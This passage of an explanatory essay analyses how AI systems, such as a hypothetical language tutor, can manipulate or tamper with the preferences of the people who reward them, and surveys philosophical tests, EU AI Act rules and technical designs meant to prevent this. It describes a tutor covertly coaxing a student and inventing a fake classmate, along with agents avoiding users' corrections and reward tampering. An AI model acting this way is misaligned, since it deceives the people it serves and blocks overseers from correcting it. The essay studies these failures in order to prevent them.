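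| Whose wants score all ten steps | AI does nothing | AI influences |
|---|---|---|
| The original wants | 100 | −1,000 |
| The new wants | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Whichever wants the person has at each step | 100 | 800 |

For Bob, most people would say that the first row is right and the 800 in the last row is unacceptable. A defender of the last row can answer that if the numbers are correct, turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist is best. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes satisfaction at different times can be added up, and that 100 points from one Bob are worth the same as 100 from the other. Philosophers dispute both assumptions. Letting the original Bob object more strongly doesn't settle the question. If he scored the first step at −1,000, influence would total −100 over ten steps and lose. But the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own score to 1,000 a step, bringing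 the total to 8,000, and each Bob could keep answering the other with a more extreme score.

For Diana, the second row looks much more reasonable. Many people who have been too tired to exercise are glad somebody got them off the couch. But her problem has the same states, actions, transitions and rewards as Bob's, so a rule that uses only these will treat the two alike. If the AI should leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, every such rule gets one of them wrong, so the reward structure alone can't identify tampering.

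Carroll and colleagues assume only for the sake of argument that the AI should influence Diana but not Bob. In their own assessment, turning Bob is undesirable, but nudging Diana is hard to assess and leaving her tired is more or less acceptable, since she may have every right to be left in peace. Someone who thinks the AI should leave both of them alone can escape the argument by going by their original wants. But the problem would return with a clearer case, such as a child who hates being read to until a teacher finds the right book, because the same numbers could apply to her.

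On this position, neither Ana's sign-up form nor her five-star rating settles whether the tutor did well. The tutor hasn't falsified her true wants, because there may be no such thing, but her new wants don't prove that it did well either. Designers can still choose which wants count as the intended ones, as they did with the diamonds in the grid. Coaxing is then tampering relative to their choice, as Armstrong's argument concluded.

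### Why not make wants part of the state?

Bob's two reward functions may seem unnecessary. His wants are facts about the world, like his address, so the state could include them. A single reward function *R*(*s*, θ, *a*) would then cover every case, and the conflict would seem to disappear.

Carroll and colleagues answer that this can mean two things. The natural interpretation is to score each step by the wants Bob has at that step. This is the last row of the table, where the AI turns him into a conspiracy theorist. It removes the conflict only by favoring present wants without saying so. The other interpretation leaves open which wants to use for which steps, so the designers still have to choose.

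They also prove that designers who have chosen whose wants count can always rewrite the problem in the standard form, with one fixed reward. The state has to include the whole history so far. The reward is zero until the last step, when the AI receives whatever value the designers assign to that history. Standard mathematics can therefore express any answer about whose wants count, including the right one if there is one, but it doesn't help anyone find the right one.

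### Does the model leave out the facts that matter?

Bob's and Diana's cases clearly differ, since the conspiracy theories are presumably false and exercise is good for people. A fair objection is that the two cases look identical only because the model omits everything that makes them different.

Carroll and colleagues concede that their argument relies partly on an incomplete description. Their main reply is that, in practice, nobody knows how to list and measure every morally relevant fact, and a system that recommends posts needs one objective for hobbies, holidays and political parties alike. They add that even perfectly measured rewards could be the same for two such different people if there is no common scale for comparing one self with another.

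The objection does show that the example of Bob and Diana can't prove that influencing him is morally the same as influencing her, or that no description could tell the two cases apart. A model with a variable for whether the person's beliefs are true would separate them, but so would a model with a variable for shoe size, so somebody has to decide that truth matters and shoe size doesn't. That decision is partly a moral one when it concerns a person's wants. For a thermometer, we can use physics to decide which facts matter, because it explains what temperature is and how a lighter distorts the reading.

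Kanwal and Tran have sketched a richer model that makes it possible to test this. It tracks the person's beliefs separately from her wants and divides the wants into layers: momentary urges, practical goals, commitments that belong to her identity, and general values. The AI tries to improve her well-being within limits. One is on how much conflict builds up between the layers. Another is on how dissatisfied she would be with the whole course of events, looking back with the wants she has at the end.

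This separates Bob from Diana. If Diana is committed to staying fit, her urge to stay on the couch conflicts with that commitment, and the nudge reduces the conflict. Bob, by contrast, ends up with worse beliefs. The distinction depends on these extra facts. The looking-back test alone would not separate the two cases, because Bob is content as a conspiracy theorist and would pass it too.

Ana's case is harder to detect. She knows she can't order a coffee in Madrid, so her beliefs are accurate, and looking back, she is happy with her drills. Her goals and urges conflicted somewhat while the tutor was coaxing her, but the conflict ended when she stopped caring about conversation. Kanwal and Tran would also limit how far an AI may shift a person's preferences. A strict enough limit would stop Ana's tutor, but it could also stop Diana's trainer and any teacher who gets a bored student to love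 a subject.

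## When is it legitimate to change what a person wants?

A thermometer has a specification, so a technician can compare it with a standard and adjust it if it reads two degrees high. People have no specification, and their wants change whether or not an AI is involved. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists adaptation, drift, learning, reflection and deliberate choice among the causes. Many of these changes are improvements, and people pay teachers and therapists partly to bring them about.

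Suppose Ana has a better tutor that never coaxes her. To practice the past tense, it shows her a short poem by Antonio Machado, and she asks for another. A year later she can hold conversations, but she mostly wants poetry from her lessons. This tutor has changed her wants as much as the one that got her to love drills, and her ratings rose in both cases. Most people would object only to making her love drills. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several tests that might explain why.

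| Test | Coaxed into drills | Led to love poetry |
|---|---|---|
| Did she consent beforehand? | No | No |
| Does she endorse the change afterwards? | Yes | Yes |
| Would the method still work if the tutor explained it? | Probably not | Yes |
| Does her new want respond to reasons? | Partly | Mostly |
| Does it fit what she wanted to want? | Not at first | Yes |

### Consent before and approval after

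Ana signed up to hold conversations, and nobody asked her about drills or poetry, so her consent doesn't distinguish between them. A line in the sign-up form saying that lessons may change her interests wouldn't either, because it would cover both. Consent is more useful when it is specific. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who asks a recommender system to influence her to learn more mathematics.

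Consenting to a large change is harder. Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves I* discusses what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls personally transformative experiences, which change a person's values. Someone deciding whether to adopt a child, for example, may have to choose with values that she won't hold afterwards. Ana was in a milder version of this position, since she couldn't know what loving poetry would be like before she loved it.

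Carroll and colleagues suggest that companies could ask users whether they approve of a change once it has happened, though they acknowledge that philosophers dispute whether a person at one time can judge for the same person at another. Asking Ana afterwards avoids the earlier difficulty, but the coaxing that made her like drills also removed her reason to complain about liking them, so she approves. If the service started rewarding the tutor for later approval, the tutor would also have an incentive to produce that approval, perhaps by telling her that ambition spoils a hobby.

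Later endorsement therefore can't justify a change by itself. Checking for it is more useful for ruling out changes. The coaxing pushes students toward approval, so if a student still objects afterwards, that is fairly strong evidence that something went wrong.

Designers could require approval from both the earlier and the later Ana. That would stop the coaxing, since she would have refused it at sign-up. It would also stop some good teaching, because people often resist things they are later right to be glad of.

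### Methods that survive an explanation

If the tutor were open about the coaxing, it would have to tell Ana that it was making conversation practice dull so that she would settle for drills and rate her lessons higher, and she would probably ask it to stop. The other tutor could tell her that it picked the poem for its verbs and thought she might like it, and she would enjoy the poem just as much.

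Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, point out that people have preferences about how their preferences form. The paper cites the philosopher Ben Colburn, who objects to hidden influence because it keeps people from correctly understanding why they want what they want. On that account, manipulation and induced addiction are unacceptable, but learning and deliberately shaping one's own character are fine. The paper also discusses "sludge", meaning tactics that serve the designer instead of the person, often by making something slower or needlessly complicated, much as the tutor did with conversation practice.

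Openness isn't enough, though. People can know exactly how an influence works and still fail to resist it, like someone who opens an app every day only to avoid losing a streak. The tutor's designers also can't disclose the coaxing if they don't know about it, and they may not know if training reinforced it because it happened to raise ratings. Carroll and colleagues add that asking users whether a system changed them is unreliable, partly because the question can prompt them to say yes.

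Another test is whether the new want responds to reasons, so that it would weaken if the reasons for it turned out to be bad. Ana can say what she likes about Machado, and she doesn't enjoy bad poems. But she can also truthfully say that she likes drills because they relax her. Nobody argued her into either taste, and requiring arguments would exclude too much. Carroll and colleagues note that graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking don't clearly seem manipulative, even though people may learn nothing new from them. True statements can be manipulative, though, as when someone who wants to keep you off a plane tells you about recent crashes.

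It is more useful to ask what Ana's tastes responded to. She loved poetry because of the poems themselves, but she rejected conversation after practice sessions that the tutor had made dull on purpose, so she was judging it by a bad sample. If the tutor had made those sessions as good as it could and Ana had still preferred drills, this objection would no longer apply, and it would be hard to say the tutor had done anything wrong.

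### Sour grapes

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished wanting something from wanting to want it. An unwilling addict wants a drug but also wants to stop wanting it, and it seems natural to side with the second desire. When Ana signed up, she wanted to become someone who speaks Spanish. Her new fondness for drills conflicts with that ambition, while a love of poetry fits it.

But that conflict ends once the coaxing has worked, and Frankfurt's willing addict, who is happy to be addicted, doesn't have that conflict either. Franklin and colleagues also warn that a weak desire to want something shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary desire. For example, someone who vaguely wishes she liked opera can reasonably skip it if she would much rather stay home.

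Ana's tutor put good conversation practice out of her reach, and she stopped wanting it. The social theorist Jon Elster described a process much like this in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls the result an adaptive preference. People stop wanting what they can't have, without noticing the change, whereas in "character planning" they set out to change themselves.

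The philosopher Martha Nussbaum uses such cases to argue that satisfaction is a poor measure of how well someone's life is going. She describes malnourished women in an Indian village without reliable clean water who apparently felt no anger about their situation until a government program encouraged them to see it differently. If deprived people can be content, Ana's contentment doesn't show that her tutor did well. Nussbaum proposes a list of basic capabilities that everyone is entitled to. Conversational Spanish is unlikely to be on it, so the list would help the women much more than it would help Ana.

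Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) replies to the critics that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing. This is plausible for, say, a runner who injures her knee and comes to love swimming. Bruckner separates the good cases from the bad ones by whether the person herself endorses the preference. Ana's taste for drills may pass this test, for the same reason it passes the test of later approval.

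However, the runner's knee really is injured, whereas Ana could have had good conversation practice all along. The tutor withheld it and got higher ratings when she adapted. It can be wise to accept a limit, but that doesn't justify imposing one on someone so that they will accept it.

### Growing into a new value

Poetry is the easier case to accept, but it isn't obvious how Ana could have helped to acquire a value she didn't have yet. Callard (2018) describes the puzzle in *The Problem of Self-Creation*. If a new value follows from a person's existing ones, she is only working out what she already cared about. If it doesn't, the change isn't her own doing. Callard answers that a person's earlier efforts can depend on the value they are aimed at acquiring, and calls this aspiration. Ana reads a second poem because she suspects there is something in the first that she can't hear yet, but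 she never tried to become someone who loves drills.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites Ammann on the difference between legitimate and illegitimate changes in values. Ammann judges a change by how it happened, not by what the person ends up wanting. One person might come to love jazz by going to concerts because he suspects he is missing something. Another might come to love it because a cult used drugs and coercive persuasion on her. Both end up with the same taste, so the taste can't explain why only the second change seems wrong. According to Ammann, the difference is that the first person directed the process and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Someone who becomes obsessed with jazz after a recommender system shows them weeks of videos falls somewhere in between.

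This is probably the best test for Ana's case, because it doesn't require anyone to decide whether her earlier or later wants have more authority, which the example of Bob and Diana showed to be difficult. She could have told the second tutor that she'd had enough poems. She could also have canceled the drills, but she didn't know anything was happening to her that she might want to stop.

The test would also forbid some changes that nearly everyone would welcome. Ammann accepts that it would generally rule out pressing a button that made the whole world peaceful. One reader objected that some good changes require a period when turning back isn't possible, like crossing a hanging bridge where stopping halfway is dangerous.

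### The four marks of manipulation

Carroll and colleagues instead ask what makes influence manipulative. They find four features in existing definitions: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Each has problems when applied to AI.

Both of Ana's tutors had an incentive to influence her, since the poetry lessons also earned high ratings. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system that chooses the order of math exercises. The system has an incentive to change what students believe, and it would be useless if it didn't act on that incentive.

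A system has intent, as the term is used here, if it can be understood as planning how its behavior will affect some objective, whether or not it has a mind. Without this condition, a tutor that tried coaxing once, by chance, while exploring during training would count as a manipulator. But somebody then has to measure intent, and researchers don't agree on how.

Covertness is the degree to which the person is unaware of what the system is trying to change. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. They would call the influence persuasion if Ana knew about it and agreed to it, and coercion if she knew about it but didn't agree. But she could be unaware of many things, including how the designers trained the tutor and how it chooses lessons, and it isn't clear which of these matter.

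Whether the tutor has harmed Ana depends on what we compare her with. If we compare her with how she was at the start, every significant change counts as harm, including learning Spanish. If we compare her with how she would have changed without the tutor, we have to decide what "without the tutor" means. Compared with having no lessons at all, Ana, who now loves drills, has lost very little. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the right comparison may be with a human tutor, with whom she could probably order coffee in Spanish by now.

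Carroll and colleagues don't settle on a definition. Covertness matters most in Ana's case because it is the clearest difference between her two tutors that we can identify without first deciding whether drills are bad for her.

### A wrong without tampering

An AI that manipulates the person giving it feedback can wrong that person, even when it does exactly what its designers wanted. Holding a lighter to a thermometer may wrong the people who rely on it, but not the thermometer itself.

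Suppose the designers stop using stars and reward the tutor according to an accurate speaking test. The tutor discovers that Ana works hardest when she feels slightly behind, so it invents a classmate, Marta, who is always one chapter ahead. Ana becomes obsessed with catching up, and within a year she speaks excellent Spanish. The reward channel has worked, because the observed reward equals the intended reward. But when Ana learns that Marta never existed, she can reasonably feel that the tutor used her.

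One could reply that the deception did her no harm and that she may even be grateful, but her gratitude is weak evidence for the same reasons that later approval is. Some philosophers also think the wrong lies in something other than the outcome. Farbod Akhlaghi, for instance, argues that people have a right to discover for themselves who they will become through life-changing choices. Carroll and colleagues mention a similar worry about nudges that do good. Changing the default on organ donor forms greatly increases registrations, but partly through inertia, and one could object that it bypasses deliberation.

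It is more plausible that bypassing someone's judgment is often a small wrong, which a large benefit can outweigh, and that lying to her for a year is a bigger one. Taken strictly, the objection would also condemn playing cheerful music in a classroom. The tutor's reward would not reflect either wrong, so making the speaking test impossible to tamper with would protect the measurement of Ana's Spanish but would not protect her from being manipulated or deceived.

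### Losing agency to a helpful AI

*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* argues that people could lose control of their lives to AI systems that never trick them and always serve their real intentions. It defines agency as people's power to control their present and future goals. Each time an AI helps someone choose what to do, it removes some options from consideration. She follows its advice because it is good, and she gradually considers fewer alternatives. Narrower intentions are easier to satisfy, so an AI that optimizes for satisfying people's intentions tends to narrow them, even if it isn't seeking power. She may not notice, since people can feel in control of actions that something else largely causes.

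Suppose Ana asks her AI tutor every week what to study next, and it always gives an excellent answer. After two years, she doesn't know how to plan her own studies. Each answer served what she really wanted at the time, so checking them one by one would reveal no problem. The paper concludes that designers should make preserving agency a separate goal instead of assuming that a system that follows people's intentions will preserve it.

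In the paper's simulations, an AI could drastically change people's values even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. This shows that small, repeated effects can add up in a simple model, but not how often they do so in people, who also push back, get bored and talk to their friends. People also delegate some decisions so that they can make others, and Ana may be glad to read Machado in the time she would have spent planning. The paper also proposes that AI systems do more of the work of judging how they affect human agency, but people might then stop making that judgment for themselves too.

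### What European law forbids

The European Union's AI Act has to turn such distinctions into a rule that regulators can apply. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the techniques are meant to materially distort someone's behavior, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision. They must also lead her to make a decision that she wouldn't otherwise have made, and it must cause significant harm to someone or be reasonably likely to. Companies that violate the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

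This ban has applied since February 2025. When the EU amended the Act in July 2026, it added two prohibitions but rolled back nothing already in force, according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The new prohibitions, quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), concern sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that regulators had announced no action under the first prohibitions a year after they took effect. In May 2026, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) said that the enforcement rules would apply only from August 2, 2026, and that most of the member states consulted saw no need yet to change the list of prohibitions.

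The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, which aren't binding, address a situation close to Ana's. They say the ban can cover a system that learns to manipulate people because manipulation "games" the human feedback used in training, even if no human intended it. So the tutor's designers couldn't defend themselves just by saying they never asked for coaxing. But if the manipulation is merely incidental, the guidelines would excuse a provider that had taken appropriate precautions against any reasonably likely significant harm.

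The guidelines distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion mainly by openness and respect for a person's own choice. For example, an AI that uses subliminal techniques to help people learn a foreign language faster is not manipulative under the guidelines if the system is transparent and users freely consent. Under this approach, Ana can agree to a method that works below her awareness, as long as she knows she is agreeing to it.

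The ban also requires significant harm, so it leaves out much of what seems wrong in Ana's case. The guidelines place a therapy chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking outside the ban, because any discomfort is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. Inventing Marta would probably be outside it too. So would coaxing Ana into drills, since failing to learn Spanish is unlikely to count as serious harm to her health or finances. The assessment could change if the tutor made many students dependent on it, because regulators also consider how many people a system affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether the harm lasts.

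Ana might do better under EU consumer law, which has no threshold of significant harm. It forbids misleading or aggressive commercial practices that are likely to make an average consumer make a decision about a purchase that she wouldn't otherwise have made. If the coaxing led Ana to renew a subscription she would have canceled, she could argue that the company had misled her, even though nothing the tutor told her about her Spanish was false.

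## Can the AI be made to serve wants that it cannot alter?

Regulators mostly step in after an AI has manipulated someone. It would be better to build a tutor that can't raise its score by coaxing Ana. Coaxing raises the score because the score depends on whatever Ana wants at the time, which the tutor can change. Researchers have designed agents that avoid the same problem with reward functions by putting the goal out of the agent's reach. These designs work quite well when the goal is a piece of code. A person's wants are harder to put out of reach, partly because the tutor has to talk to that person.

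### Scoring the future by today's reward function

The computer scientist Schmidhuber ran into reward function tampering while designing agents that could rewrite any part of their own code. He solved it by having the agent judge possible futures by its current reward function. Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimization. At step *k*, an ordinary agent maximizes the sum of *R*(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>, θ<sub>*t*</sub>) over all later steps *t*, so it can gain by changing the later values of θ. The redesigned agent instead maximizes the sum of *R*(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>, θ<sub>*k*</sub>). It can't change θ<sub>*k*</sub>, which is already fixed when it acts.

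Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, gives much the same reason for not becoming a methamphetamine addict. As an addict he might be satisfied with the drug, but he would stop valuing his health and family, which he cares about now.

The agent will apply the same rule later, but with whatever reward function it has by then. If a user corrects its reward function at noon, so that it rewards diamonds instead of rocks, the agent may spend the morning pushing rocks into the goal area and the afternoon pushing them out again. Everitt and colleagues distinguish agents that plan for such changes from agents that ignore them.

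An agent that plans for changes to its reward function has a reason to prevent them. In the grid of rocks and diamonds, it starts with a reward function that wrongly favors rocks, so it avoids the user and the parameter squares and gathers rocks. An agent that ignores changes picks each action as if it would follow its current reward function forever. It has no reason to avoid the user, so the user corrects it and it then collects diamonds. Everitt and colleagues think the choice between the two depends on whether designers care more about protecting the reward function from accidents or about letting the user change it.

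Suppose a friend is likely to get Ana interested in poetry after the fourth of her ten sessions. The tutor would then switch from conversation lessons to poetry. By her present wants, a good conversation lesson is worth 6 points and a poetry lesson is worth 4. A tutor that plans for the change expects 4 × 6 + 6 × 4 = 48 points instead of 60. If it can prevent the change by using one session, worth 3 points, to belittle the friend's taste, it will do so, because it then expects 57. A tutor that ignores the change expects 60 points from teaching conversation in every session, and belittling the friend's taste would only lower that to 57. It therefore leaves the friend alone and teaches poetry once Ana wants it.

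The tutor that ignores changes in what Ana wants is better for her here, but it also does nothing to avoid causing such changes by accident. If easy warm-up exercises happened to make her fond of drills, it would switch to drills without having counted the change in her wants as a loss.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) turns the principle into a working safeguard. When the agent has a surprising new experience, the program makes two copies of the agent and trains one with the experience and one without. It scores both by the agent's current estimate of what is valuable, and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. In the paper's version of rocks and diamonds, a switch changes the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10. Ordinary agents exploited loopholes like this one. Across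 four gridworlds and three simulated robots, the protected agents did about as well as agents trained on the true reward, which the protected agents never saw. They did not achieve this just by refusing to learn, since agents that stopped learning after their initial training did much worse on the robot tasks.

The safeguard needs some early experience without any tampering, because otherwise the agent can't tell real progress from cheating. Opryshko and colleagues provided this in the gridworlds by removing the opportunity to cheat during initial training. The nearest equivalent for Ana would be ratings she gave before the tutor could influence her. Even then, the tutor would have trouble recognizing a good change in her preferences. If she gave a poetry lesson a 9, the tutor would probably discard that experience, just as it would discard a 9 for drills, because learning from either would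 lead to fewer of the lessons she used to prefer.

### Keeping to Ana's first wants

The simplest way to apply this to a person is to score every session by the wants she had at the start. Under this rule, coaxing Ana and then giving her drills earns 30 over ten sessions instead of 78. Good teaching still earns 60, so the tutor chooses it.

Carroll and colleagues call this the initial-reward objective. They think some existing training may resemble it, since developers can learn a model of a person's preferences and then train an AI on that fixed model. Kanwal and Tran similarly note that methods that infer goals from demonstrations favor the early wants those demonstrations reveal.

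An AI that serves the wants a person had at one time may lock him into them. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a therapy chatbot learns the preferences of a man named Charlie while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot then has a reason to encourage those patterns, even if he would have come to question them. With the same objective, an AI that learns Bob's wants after he has become a conspiracy theorist does best by keeping him one, and by turning him back if he recovers. Relearning his wants from time to time may not help, because he may say each time that he wants to stay as he is.

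An AI that serves someone's initial wants might still change those wants, as Carroll and colleagues show with an example adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him, but if he did become a poet, he would hate it.

In their example, each further step of encouragement is worth −10 to Derek once he is a poet. Suppose the original Derek values each step of encouragement at 10 and each step of being left alone at 0. By his original wants, ten steps of encouragement are worth 100 and ten steps of being left alone are worth 0, so the assistant makes him a poet and keeps him one. By the wants he has at each step, the first step of encouragement is worth 10 and the other nine are worth −10 each, for a total of −80.

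The assistant kept serving Derek's original wants, and it changed him because the future that ranks highest by those wants is one in which he no longer has them. Fixing the goal removes the AI's incentive to replace it with an easier one, but the AI can still have a reason to change the person if that helps achieve the original goal.

Someone could defend the assistant, since people sometimes care more about an achievement than about enjoying it. That defense is more convincing for one hard year of writing than for a lifetime. Carroll and colleagues point out that the objective puts no limit on how miserable the later Derek may be, and he has no way to stop it.

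### Learning a goal without steering it

Designers could also let the AI learn the goal as it goes along, as long as it can't steer what it learns. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, explain this requirement using the example of a child choosing between banking and medicine. The child asks one parent and treats the answer as final. Banking is the easier goal and is worth 10 points to the child, while medicine is worth 1.

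Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". Asking the mother then amounts to choosing banking as the goal. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process like this *riggable*, because the learner's actions can change which goal it expects to end up with.

Now suppose each parent is equally likely to give either answer, whatever the other would say. The child faces even odds whichever parent it asks, so the process isn't riggable. It is still *influenceable*, because if the parents disagree, the goal depends on whom the child asks.

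If the parents are certain to agree, asking either one only reveals a fact about the family. The process is then *uninfluenceable*, since the goal depends on the world and not on what the agent does. Everitt and colleagues use the term more loosely, for any process whose expected result is the same whatever the agent does.

An AI may still tamper with a process when it cannot change the odds. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin flip decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program gets a point if its own side wins. Before the flip, it can reverse the rule so that it gets the point if the other side wins. The chance that it gets the point for a white victory is one half either way, so the process isn't riggable. But the program will reverse the rule, since it is much easier to lose at chess on purpose than to win.

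Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents in a small grid containing the two parents, money for a banker and a stethoscope for a doctor. The agents lost 0.1 points for each move. The researchers counted the mother's answer as the correct goal and compared ordinary agents with agents that pursued whatever goal she would name if asked.

| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent does | Its true reward | Reward of the other agent |
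|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor", as the agent knows | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor", as the agent knows | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, but the agent doesn't know which | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the ordinary agent makes a pointless trip to hear an answer it can already predict, because the money counts fully only after the mother has spoken. Going straight to the money would have been better by either goal. In the second row, the agent avoids asking because, until it asks, it gives each goal half the weight and so still values the money at 5. A tutor built this way might avoid asking Ana what she wants if it suspected that the answer was conversation.

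Ana's answers are riggable when the tutor's lessons can shape them. Making the learning process uninfluenceable would also reduce her control over it. Armstrong and colleagues expect that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so to prevent this, designers would have to decide a great deal in advance.

### Treating her wants as a hidden fact

One uninfluenceable design treats the goal as a fact that the AI can't see or change. In an assistance game, a person knows the goal, the AI doesn't, and both get the same reward for achieving it. The AI treats what the person says and does only as evidence of the goal. A tutor like this would gain nothing by forging a five-star rating, since it would know that the rating wasn't evidence about Ana. In the grid of rocks and diamonds, the agent goes to the user as soon as possible to learn the goal. Everitt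 and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, such an agent could interfere with people's feedback only to make it more informative. That can still be harmful, since the agent might interrogate someone to find out what she wants.

Researchers have made good progress on solving these games. *AssistanceZero* (2025) scales them up to a Minecraft-like setting with about 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals, whereas earlier work mostly used small grids and simple goals such as collecting lemons. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) presents the first efficient learning methods with a proven guarantee. Even if the person's wants differ in every round, she and the assistant earn, in the long run, at least about 63 percent of what they would have earned with the best fixed pair of strategies. No efficient method can guarantee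 a higher percentage unless a standard assumption in computer science is false.

However, this guarantee requires that the whole sequence of wants be fixed before the first round. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that learning has fundamental limits if the wants can respond to earlier rounds. Those limits concern an opponent who chooses the wants to make learning hard, which most people don't do. Still, the guarantee covers Ana only if her interests shift for reasons such as the seasons, and not because of her lessons.

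The single utility function that the AI in an assistance game tries to estimate may also not exist. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that it doesn't if some human values truly can't be compared. The evidence that people form preferences while answering questions raises a similar problem, because asking Ana what she wants could create a want that the tutor then mistakes for one she already had.

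Armstrong's essay *Heroin model* describes a worse failure in a variant of his heroin example, where an AI treats a man's preferences as an unchangeable fact but changes them anyway. The man will desperately seek more heroin if the AI forces it on him, and will mildly avoid it otherwise.

At first the AI knows little about people. It considers simple preferences more likely than complicated ones and has some idea that people think heroin is bad, so it doesn't force heroin on a man. Then it learns exactly how he would react if he were forced to take heroin and if he weren't. If he always acts rationally on what he wants, as the AI assumes, only one preference fits both reactions. He must strongly want heroin if someone forces it on him and mildly want to avoid it if nobody does. If satisfying a strong want is worth 2 and satisfying a mild one is worth 1, the AI should force the heroin on him.

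The AI behaved well when it was ignorant but badly once it could predict him perfectly. The mistake is assuming that he is rational, and as with Alice's poker hand, observing more of his behavior can't correct it.

A commenter objected that the AI's choice depends on an arbitrary comparison. The man would behave the same way if everything after a forced injection were worth 1,000 points less to him, but the AI would then leave him alone. The commenter suggested that the AI look at whether he tries to bring about or prevent the injection and, if he does neither, treat the two situations as equally good. Armstrong had taken the desperate search for heroin as a sign of high reward. The commenter asked why it couldn't be a sign of how awful it is to go without, and the reply was that this was a good point.

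The objection shows that the AI wouldn't necessarily force the heroin, but it is less reassuring about covert influence, because people can't try to prevent influence they don't know about. A tutor could conclude that Ana has always had one fixed preference: to want conversation if left alone and to want drills even more if coaxed. Since she never resisted the coaxing, her behavior would give the tutor no reason to think she minded it.

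### The wants she would have had otherwise

Armstrong and colleagues use an envelope to illustrate another way to make a learning process uninfluenceable. If someone tells an AI to pursue the goal that she wrote in an envelope an hour ago, the AI can't change that goal. If she tells it to pursue the goal that will be in the envelope in an hour, the AI can write one itself. But she could tell it to pursue the goal that *would have been* in the envelope in an hour if she had never switched the AI on. The AI could still write its own note, but the note would be no evidence of what she would have written.

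Everitt and colleagues apply this to the grid. The designers choose a baseline policy of walking to the user and staying there. The agent predicts that the user would then have corrected its reward function to favor diamonds, so it collects diamonds, whatever it does to the actual parameters. This doesn't require assuming that people are rational, because the agent can learn by observation how they update reward functions, as long as the process works the same way under the baseline policy.

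Carroll and colleagues call the corresponding rule for people the natural-shifts objective. The AI scores each step by the wants the person would have had at that moment if the AI had done nothing. When those wants are uncertain, it weights the possibilities by their probability. The rule allows for people who change their minds on their own, so it causes less lock-in than scoring by initial wants.

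Suppose Ana would have come to love drills by her sixth session with probability *p*, even without the tutor's help. She would then rate drills 9 and conversation 3. With her original wants, she rates drills 3 and conversation 6. The expected value of drills is therefore 3(1 − *p*) + 9*p* = 3 + 6*p*, and that of conversation is 6(1 − *p*) + 3*p* = 6 − 3*p*. Drills have the higher expected value when *p* is above one third, so the tutor should then give her drills even if the real Ana, who has enjoyed her lessons, still wants conversation.

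The rule also treats a good influence as if it had never happened. If Ana would never have read Machado without the tutor, her request for another poem doesn't count. Everitt and colleagues warn that such an agent may ignore a real correction from its user because she wouldn't have made it under the baseline policy. The rule doesn't protect Derek either, because if he would have kept his ambition without the assistant, the assistant still has a reason to make him a poet.

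Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that such baselines are hard to define in practice, and judging harm ran into the same problem. Without any lessons, Ana might have lost interest in Spanish within a month, and the tutor would then have to serve someone who no longer wanted to learn it.

Everitt and colleagues propose combining uninfluenceable learning with an agent that ignores possible changes to its own learning process. If the learning causes problems, the user can replace it, and the agent has no reason to stop her. For Ana, this could be a setting that makes the tutor go by what she wants now. The tutor would have no reason to hide the setting, but Ana would have to realize that she needed it.

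### Rewards based on the AI's own model of the world

Hibbard proposes a different remedy, computing the reward from the agent's model of the world instead of from its current observations. He uses his dogs as an example. He can't see or hear them, so he believes they are resting in the kitchen and is reasonably content about them. He cares about the dogs as he believes them to be, so he has no reason to deceive himself about how they are doing.

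Hibbard checks the idea in a tiny world with three hidden switches, each on or off. The agent normally observes two of them and earns a point whenever its own setting matches the third. It also has a delusion box, which lets it replace its observations with anything it chooses. The switches follow a pattern that the agent can learn, but at every step there is a 1 percent chance that one of them does the opposite. The agent therefore has to keep watching to guess well, and Hibbard proves that it won't use the box. If the pattern never failed, an agent that had learned it could stop watching and would no longer have this reason to avoid the box.

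The designers also have to describe the goal before they know what the agent's model will look like. Hibbard's example is a reward for John Smith being healthy, which requires the agent to find both John Smith and his health in the model it has learned. Everitt and colleagues add that the reward function has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. If one version of the model represents 90 percent confidence as (0.9, 0.1) and a later version represents it as (0.1, 0.9), the same reward function will encourage the opposite behavior. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also constructs agents that delude themselves even though their utility depends on the state of the world, so the method does not guarantee that an agent will avoid self-delusion.

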